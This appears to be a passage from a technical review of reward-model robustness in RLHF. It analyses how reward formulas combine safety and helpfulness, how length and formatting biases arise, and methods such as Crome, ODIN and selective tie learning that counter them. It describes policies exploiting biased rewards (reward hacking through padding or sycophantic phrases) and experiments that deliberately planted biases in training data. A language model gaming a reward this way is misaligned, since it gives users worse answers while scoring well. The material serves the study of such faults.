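The reward R equals S(H + 2). Its slope in H is S, so more helpfulness raises the reward of a safe response and lowers that of an unsafe one. Its slope in S is H + 2, which is at least 1, so more safety always raises the reward. Because H + 2 is positive, every safe response gets a positive reward and every unsafe one gets a negative reward.

| Response | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
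| Safe and helpful | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.32 |
| Safe but unhelpful | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.20 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.20 |
| Unsafe and helpful | −0.8 | 0.9 | −2.32 |

The formula isn't arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also wanted it to reduce to a single score when only one matters. With S fixed at 1 the reward is H + 2, and with H fixed at −1 it is S. They assumed that the slope in H depends only on S, and proved that every formula with this property and the conditional direction has the form

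R = F(S)·H + S − C₂·F(S) + c,

where F(S) has the same sign as S, and C₂ and c are constants. Setting F(S) = S, C₂ = −1 and c = 0 gives their version.

The formula favours caution. A safe but useless refusal (S = 1, H = −1) earns 1, and a perfectly helpful response (H = 1) earns as much only if its safety score is at least one third. Errors near S = 0 are more troubling. If a harmless answer about medicines gets a safety score of −0.2 instead of 0.2, the reward pushes the policy to make that answer less helpful. Such errors seem likely in STAIR because the language model rates its own responses. The method improved both safety and general helpfulness, but those results reflect its whole training procedure rather than the formula alone.

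The same form would also work for expressed confidence, which should raise the reward of a correct answer and lower that of a wrong one. Let S be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let H be 1 for a confident answer and −0.5 for a hedged one. The rewards are then 3 for correct and confident, 1.5 for correct and hedged, −1.5 for wrong and hedged, and −3 for wrong and confident. Current reward models violate this order when they score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. To use the formula, a reward model would have to judge correctness, which is the main difficulty.

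### A lower bound from training two heads together

Attribute ratings are expensive to collect, while simple comparisons are plentiful. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one language model with two linear layers, or heads, on both kinds of data. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other predicts K attribute ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Both losses shape the internal features that the heads share.

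Write s(y) for the single score of a response and m(y) for the plain average of its predicted attribute scores. The theorem says that there are constants c and ε ≥ 0 such that, for every response,

m(y) ≥ c·s(y) − ε.

The researchers conclude that a high single score ensures respectable quality across the attributes, even if a developer ignores the attribute head when scoring. This conclusion assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, that both heads have reached the best possible fit, and that attribute ratings on the whole rise in the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses.

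That interpretation is stronger than the inequality supports. With bounded features and fixed heads, both scores are bounded, so the inequality holds for any c if ε is large enough. The result is informative only if ε is small, but the theorem establishes only that ε depends on the bound and on the variances and covariances in the data.

The inequality also does not establish monotonicity. Suppose c is 0.5 and ε is 1. A response with a single score of 4 must have an attribute average of at least 1, and one with a single score of 6 must average at least 2. The first could average 3 and the second 2, because a higher single score only raises the minimum attribute average. Verbosity counts towards that average like any other attribute, so a wordy response can make up for a loss of correctness.

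The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the attribute head's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9. The researchers also trained policies against the single score and evaluated them with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. The larger model's scores rose throughout training, but they fell when policies were trained against a reward model that separated only length from quality. This is better evidence that the method is robust in general than that it removes length bias, because the larger model could have its own length bias.

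### Length bias inside a predicted attribute

All these combination rules constrain how the reward responds to predicted attribute scores. A developer wants the reward to respond correctly to the attributes themselves, but the predictions can be systematically wrong.

Suppose a model predicts helpfulness as

predicted helpfulness = h + 0.6·log₂(L/100),

where h is the true helpfulness and L the length in words. The reward is 0.65 times this prediction, with every other attribute equal. The combination is perfectly monotonic, because the only weight is positive. Yet a response with h = 2.5 and 100 words earns 1.63, while one with h = 2 and 400 words has a predicted helpfulness of 3.2 and earns 2.08. The worse response wins, and no check of the weights would reveal why.

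A verbosity score with a weight of −0.4 can help only as long as the score increases with length. Here is a response with h = 2 at four lengths, assuming predicted verbosity rises by one point each time length doubles and stops at 4, the top of the scale.

| Words | Predicted helpfulness | Predicted verbosity | Reward without verbosity | Reward with verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
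| 200 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.08 | 0.48 |
| 800 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.47 | 0.87 |

Up to 400 words, the two effects almost cancel, and an invariance test on any of the first three lengths would pass. Beyond that, the verbosity score can't rise but the helpfulness score can, so padding raises the reward again. At 800 words, the padded response scores higher than the better one with h = 2.5 and 100 words, which scores 0.83 after its own verbosity is deducted. A shape test with three levels would also miss this if it stopped at 400 words, but a policy that gains from longer responses might exceed that length.

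How much length bias a reward model learns depends largely on the ratings used to train it. In the original HelpSteer data, the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.26, and ArmoRM learned five of its scores from those ratings. In HelpSteer2, the correlation was 0.06. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning on the HelpSteer2 scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with no penalty on verbosity, and the average response went from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. This suggests that length bias had little effect on those three scores. But the training lasted only 64 steps, and a different penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, so a small bias might not have had time to show.

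The same researchers argue that predicting verbosity separately helps a model distinguish it from quality. It may, but the design doesn't guarantee it, because both predictions use the same internal features, and the helpfulness layer can use any feature that the verbosity layer uses.

Separate scores make the fault easier to find. A tester can pad a response without changing its content and see whether predicted helpfulness, correctness or verbosity changes. With a single score, the tester would see only the net change, which in the table is 0.02 between 100 and 400 words. If padding raises predicted helpfulness, changing the weights can at best hide the error over some range of lengths. To remove it, the developer has to retrain the helpfulness predictor on examples that include long, unhelpful responses and short, helpful ones.

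## Training reward models to respond to some attributes and ignore others

Retraining can remove a length preference only if the new examples outweigh whatever taught it. The clearest evidence on how many examples that takes comes from an experiment that added biases rather than removing them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) created strong preferences for lists and bold type with biased pairs that made up less than 1% of the training data.

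### How little data creates a preference

The researchers started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the format under study. They then collected responses with lists or bold text from several open language models, paired each with a copy that had only the formatting removed, and added these pairs to the training data with the formatted version as the winner. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 such pairs for each format. A model that ignores formatting should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

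| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and the first 100 or so produced most of the preference for lists. So few were enough partly because the deletions had removed all lists from the rest of the data, leaving nothing to contradict the new pairs. Each new pair also differed only in format, so the model could lower its loss on that pair only by rewarding the format. The same 500 pairs would probably have had less effect in data where lists appear among both preferred and rejected responses.

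The mechanism can also weaken a preference, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues could do so with only 500 to 1,000 rewritten comparisons per attribute.

Deleting the biased data is a poor alternative. Trained on all the data, a reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format brought these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%, but it cost 57% of the data. Accuracy on the ordinary chat items of RewardBench fell from 98.3% to 92.2%, and on safety from 83.1% to 75.5%. (Zhang and colleagues treat the 57.5% in the table as bias that survives deletion. With 200 test pairs, and 49.0% for the later model, it could also be chance.)

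A policy trained with DPO on responses scored by a deliberately biased reward model used more bold text and lists than before. The effect was stronger when the researchers trained the policy in rounds and scored new responses in each one. After the first round, on 20,000 prompts, the policy was already about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 at once.

### Crome: pairs for direction and ties for invariance

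Crome, the method that *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces, turns the monotonicity test and the invariance test into training data. It works as follows:

1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) reads each question and lists the attributes that should matter for it, such as accuracy or conciseness.
2. The same model rewrites the better answer to make it worse in one of these attributes, and the worse answer to make it better in one. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version with more of the attribute wins.
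3. Some pairs, both original and rewritten, go under a new question that has nothing to do with either answer. These pairs count as ties.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data scores all the new pairs. Crome keeps those on which that model is wrong or unsure.
5. The final reward model trains on the original comparisons and the remaining new pairs.

One question asks for a table of two causes of global warming. Gemini wrote a more accurate version of the losing answer by explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat, which lengthened it, and a more concise version by cutting words. Both versions rank above the original, so a rule such as "longer is better" fails on the pair with the concise version.

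The ties pair two answers with a question that neither one addresses, whereas an invariance test would change only a spurious attribute. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy appear under a question about the wiring standards RS232 and RS485. Neither answer is useful there, so differences in accuracy or detail no longer matter. Differences in length or style shouldn't matter either, so nobody has to name the spurious attributes.

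Write d for the difference between the scores of two tied answers. The loss is

−Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − λ Σ ½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The first sum runs over the original comparisons and the rewritten pairs, and the second runs over the ties. λ was 1 in the experiments. (The published formula has an extra minus sign on the second term, which would push tied scores apart if taken literally.) A tie adds 0.69 to the loss when the scores are equal, 0.81 when they differ by 1, and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

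### What Crome gained

Crome's main results come from a pairwise model, which predicts the better of two responses without necessarily scoring each one. In this setting, the RewardBench average was 87.8 for Crome, 81.2 for standard training and 82.5 for RRM, an earlier method that adds responses borrowed from other questions. On reWordBench, Crome's pairwise model beat RRM's on 21 of 23 transformations, none of which were in Crome's training data, and by 9.1 points overall. For an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Crome raised the RewardBench average from 79.1 to 85.5, compared with 83.5 for RRM. Crome's advantage over RRM there was largest on safety (84.1 against 73.1), but it did worse than RRM on the hardest chat items (65.8 against 69.2).

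Crome probably does not just copy Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that writes its data, since the trained model beat Gemini by 2.9 points on RewardBench.

To test for length bias, the researchers selected 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The model with standard training chose the correct response in 65.3% of these pairs, RRM in 68.6% and Crome in 83.1%. A model that favoured short responses would also do well on this test, and the paper doesn't report results for pairs in which the correct response was longer. But Crome's overall average also rose, so it can't just have replaced a preference for long responses with one for short responses.

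Policies trained with Crome still wrote long answers. After DPO, their responses averaged 3,445 characters, compared with 3,572 for the standard reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 59.9% with Crome and 52.4% with the standard reward model. Crome's raw win rate was 78.5%, so the policy still gained 18.6 points from the length of its answers.

One explanation may lie in the ties. Take the reward

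r = m·(h + 0.8·log₂(L/100)),

where m is 1 if the answer addresses the question and 0 if it doesn't, h is its helpfulness and L its length in words. Every off-topic answer scores 0, so every tie is perfect, but an on-topic answer still gains 0.8 each time it doubles in length. Equal scores for irrelevant answers don't logically require equal treatment of relevant ones. Any correction for relevant answers has to come from the rewritten pairs, or from the way the network happens to generalise.

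The first version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (June 2025) compares off-topic ties with ties under the original question, for which Gemini rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Off-topic ties gave the best result on RewardBench, 5.4 points above RRM, while content-matched ties gave the best result on reWordBench, 12.5 points above RRM. However, the content never matches exactly, so some of these "ties" contain a real difference in quality.

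That version also proves a theorem about an idealised form of the method. If rewrites are perfect and the true reward depends on only a few attributes, the error in the learned weights grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so even thousands of unnamed ones add little error. The proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one, which is false for length whenever adding useful detail makes a response longer.

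### Rewriting for length alone

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, apply the same idea to length only. They took only pairs in which a reward model preferred the longer response, and used GPT-4o-mini to change the length of responses without changing their meaning. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewritten comparisons reversed the model's preference. This happened for 47.4% of these 49,861 pairs.

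The training data then contain two kinds of comparison. In one, B beats a version of A cut to B's length. In the other, A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. The first label is the weak point because it comes from the reward model's own scores at equal length, and no human has checked whether B is better.

On conversations where people had preferred a clearly shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what guessing would give. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed near chance, moving from 48.6% to 50.6%, so the reward model seems to have lost its length preference without learning much about quality. Yet a policy trained on it nearly doubled its length-controlled win rate, from 19.0% to 37.2%, while its responses shrank from 2,048 to 1,118 characters. These results are hard to reconcile, and they make RewardBench accuracy look like a poor guide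 to training results for models this small (3 billion parameters).

### Separate heads for length and quality

Other methods leave the comparisons as they are and change the model or its loss. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two linear heads that read the same internal state. One produces a quality score q and the other a length score l. Training has two parts:

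1. The sum q + l has to predict people's choices, through the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. An extra term, |corr(q, L)| − corr(l, L), penalises any correlation between q and the response's length L and rewards correlation between l and L.

The developer then discards the length head and uses q alone, hoping that l, rather than q, has captured whatever part of people's choices length explains.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to formatting by counting bold words and list items instead of tokens. The preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with almost no loss on RewardBench. Unlike length, some formats are missing from most responses. Fewer than 2% of responses in some datasets contain bold text, so many training batches have none, and a correlation with a count that is always zero is undefined. In a test on bold text alone,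 chat accuracy fell to 84.2%. It recovered to 98.0% when the researchers grouped the pairs by format and skipped the extra term where the format was absent.

ODIN reliably shortens responses but often makes them no better. In the AlpacaEval experiment with Crome, the policy trained on ODIN's score wrote 1,866 characters on average, about half as much as the policy trained on a standard reward model, but its length-controlled win rate was 41.5%, compared with 52.4% for the standard model's policy. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with ODIN lowered the policy's win rate from 17.0% to 12.2%. Researchers with a rival method ran both comparisons, and Kim and colleagues used their own reimplementation on a small model, so ODIN may do better when its developers run it.

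Zero correlation with length is also a weak requirement. A reward model could score responses by length alone, giving 0 at 100 words, 1 at 200 and 0 at 300, and its scores on one response of each length would still have zero correlation with length.

### Making the score independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, ask for more. They want the whole distribution of scores to be the same at every length, which would rule out that peak. Their method sorts responses into M groups by length and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

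λ × the sum of MMD(scores in group i, scores in group j) over all pairs of groups.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. For a family of smooth functions, it is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, so it is zero if the distributions are identical. The same penalty works for any attribute that a developer can use to sort responses into groups.

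As the researchers say, a score that ignores length must be independent of length, but independence doesn't prove that the score ignores length. The first half of that claim relies on their causal diagram, in which the part of a response that length doesn't affect is unrelated to length. But in real data, careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate. Suppose quality averages 1 among short responses and 2 among long ones. A reward equal to quality is then penalized because it correlates with length. The model can avoid the penalty by subtracting 1 point from every long response, but then a short answer padded until it counts as long loses a point only because of the added length.

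A second version, the conditional penalty, reduces this risk by comparing chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. Long responses can then score higher on average if people chose them more often.

The conditional version did best in a sycophancy test. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, trained reward models on these comparisons, and used them to train policies. With a standard reward model, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 62.6% with the ordinary penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. For length, raising λ made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues treat this as a reduction in bias, but didn't test when it would become overcorrection.

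The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, each dataset of reviews linked positive opinions to one topic, such as food. The conditional version raised average accuracy at classifying Yelp reviews from about 70% to 98%, but lowered it on film reviews from about 74% to 59%. The ordinary penalty reached about 88% on film reviews, so a developer would have to try both versions.

### Splitting the internal state without a list

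ODIN and the MMD penalty work only on attributes that somebody has named. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (January 2026) tries to do without a list:

1. An encoder turns the reward model's internal state into two smaller vectors. One, c, should hold what matters for the reward, and the other, n, everything else.
2. The reward head reads only c. A penalty on the amount of information in c discourages it from carrying more than it needs.
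3. A decoder has to reconstruct the original internal state from c and n together, so the encoder can't simply throw information away.
4. A second head tries to predict people's choices from n. Training improves this head but reverses its gradient before it reaches the encoder, which therefore learns to remove from n anything that predicts choices.

Such a model can't learn from the preference data alone which attributes are spurious. If people chose longer responses more often, length predicts their choices. The fourth step then pushes length out of n, and the only other place for it is c, which determines the reward. The information penalty may remove it from c, but only if the penalty for keeping length outweighs the gain in accuracy.

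The results are better than this argument suggests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of responses in the test data. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained and tested on clean data, while their model lost 1.7. Their model relied on the phrase much less than the standard one did, even though the phrase predicted people's choices in the training data.

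The evidence on length is weaker. The average reward for chosen solutions to mathematics problems varied little between length groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. But this compares solutions to different problems, some of which need longer solutions than others, and no experiment tested whether padding a solution changed its score. The method improved accuracy over standard training by 2.2 points for mathematics and 1.7 for dialogue.

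### Choosing which ties to train on

In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues return to ties and ask which ones are worth the training time. They build on earlier theory that traces reliance on spurious attributes to two properties of preference data. Chosen responses may have more of the attribute on average, or the attribute may correlate with real quality and so get some of the credit for it. Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't help because they have both properties, whereas a tie between two equally good responses has neither.

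A tie changes the model only if the model currently gives the two responses different scores. If that difference, the margin, is m, the tie pulls the scores together with a force proportional to tanh(m/2). With a margin of 0.2 the force is 10% of its maximum, and with a margin of 2 it is 76%. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Train on the ordinary comparisons.
2. Take chosen responses and change only their spurious attributes with a known transformation, so that each new version ties with its original.
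3. Score both versions and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.
4. Train again from the start on the ordinary comparisons plus these ties, with the winner of each tie picked at random.

The researchers also derive a more exact ranking, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious attributes, accounting for the opposing effect of the rest of the data. Some ties increase that reliance. This ranking requires gradients and curvature, whereas ranking by margin requires only a score for each response. Ranking by margin did about as well in most experiments and better in one.

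In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended only on price, distance, star rating and some random variation, but seven other details, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in the training data and negatively correlated with it in the test data. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. In a similar test with emojis planted in safe responses, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

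These language models were policies trained with DPO, and the researchers' only separate reward model was a small network trained on artificial data. The method also requires valid ties, which are hard to produce for length because no program can lengthen an answer with a guarantee that its quality stays the same, whereas a program can delete emojis without changing the content.

### When the user wants a longer answer

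Where these methods address length, they treat it as something to ignore. Bu and colleagues object that how length should affect the reward depends on the question. They contrast asking what makes garlic spicy, where people want a direct answer, with asking for an explanation simple enough for a five-year-old, where they argue people prefer more detail. On their data, ODIN matched human preferences less often than an uncorrected reward model did.

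Their adaptive method starts like ODIN, with a quality score q and a length score l. It adds a third head that reads only the prompt x and returns a weight p(x). The reward is

r = q + p(x)·l.

The method therefore removes length from the quality score, then adds it back in proportion to how much the prompt seems to need it. The weight p(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so making a response longer doesn't raise it. To separate q from l, training penalises correlation between q and length and pushes the two heads' weights towards orthogonality.

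This reward model agreed with people on 63.2% of comparisons, one percentage point more than the uncorrected one, and the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.02. The gain in accuracy is small, but comparisons of the trained policies also favored the adaptive reward. The policy trained with it beat the one trained with the uncorrected reward in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, with responses about an eighth shorter. ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%.

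Bu and colleagues also tested whether the method responded to length where human ratings did. On questions from four online forums, they lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. Across the forums, this change followed the link between length and human ratings more closely for the adaptive method than for ODIN.

The reply only partly answers the objection. The weight p(x) is learned from the same comparisons as the rest of the model, so it reflects where judges chose longer answers, whether or not users benefited from them. If judges skim answers to legal questions and pick whichever looks more thorough, the third head will learn to favour longer answers to legal questions. And since l mostly rises with length, the formula can favour longer or shorter answers to a prompt but can't easily favour a 200-word answer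 over both a 100-word and a 400-word one.

The researchers didn't find length bias in every combination of model and dataset they tried, which is a good reason to measure it before correcting for it.

### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed beforehand | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | A language model that can name and edit the relevant attributes | Higher scores for improved answers, equal scores for off-topic ones |
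| Kim and colleagues | Rewrites that change length or content alone | Choices based on content at equal length |
| ODIN | A count for each spurious attribute | No correlation between quality score and count |
| Wang and colleagues | Groups for each spurious attribute | The same distribution of scores in every group |
| Factored representation | No list | A score based on as little information as possible |
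| Selective tie learning | A way to change spurious attributes and leave quality alone | Equal scores for both versions |
| Adaptive correction | Length, and comparisons that show when it matters | A length effect that depends on the prompt |

Only Crome and the factored representation work without a list of spurious attributes. Crome relies on a language model to judge which attributes should matter, so if that model treats thoroughness as good in itself, some length bias will come back as a relevant attribute. The factored representation relies on compression, which favours strong predictors of people's choices whether or not they are legitimate. A method that names the spurious attribute seems safer for a fault the developer already knows about, such as length bias. Crome and the factored representation could be useful for faults that haven't been named, such as the preference for triple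 spaces.

None of the seven methods guarantees that the reward function will have a particular shape. The examples and loss terms they add only encourage one, as a penalty on a network's slope does. In the factored representation, the reward head has no access to n, but length isn't guaranteed to be encoded in n. Subtracting a length curve after training doesn't guarantee a particular shape either, but it is much easier to undo.

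Comparisons also indicate which answer is better, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry loss on an improved answer keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so it doesn't train the model to add less reward for a fifth worked example than for the first. Ties do set a target for the gap, but only zero. A developer could set other targets by labeling intermediate steps with probabilities, for example 73% for adding the first example and 52% for adding the fifth, which correspond to gaps of about 1 and 0.1. None of these methods does this.
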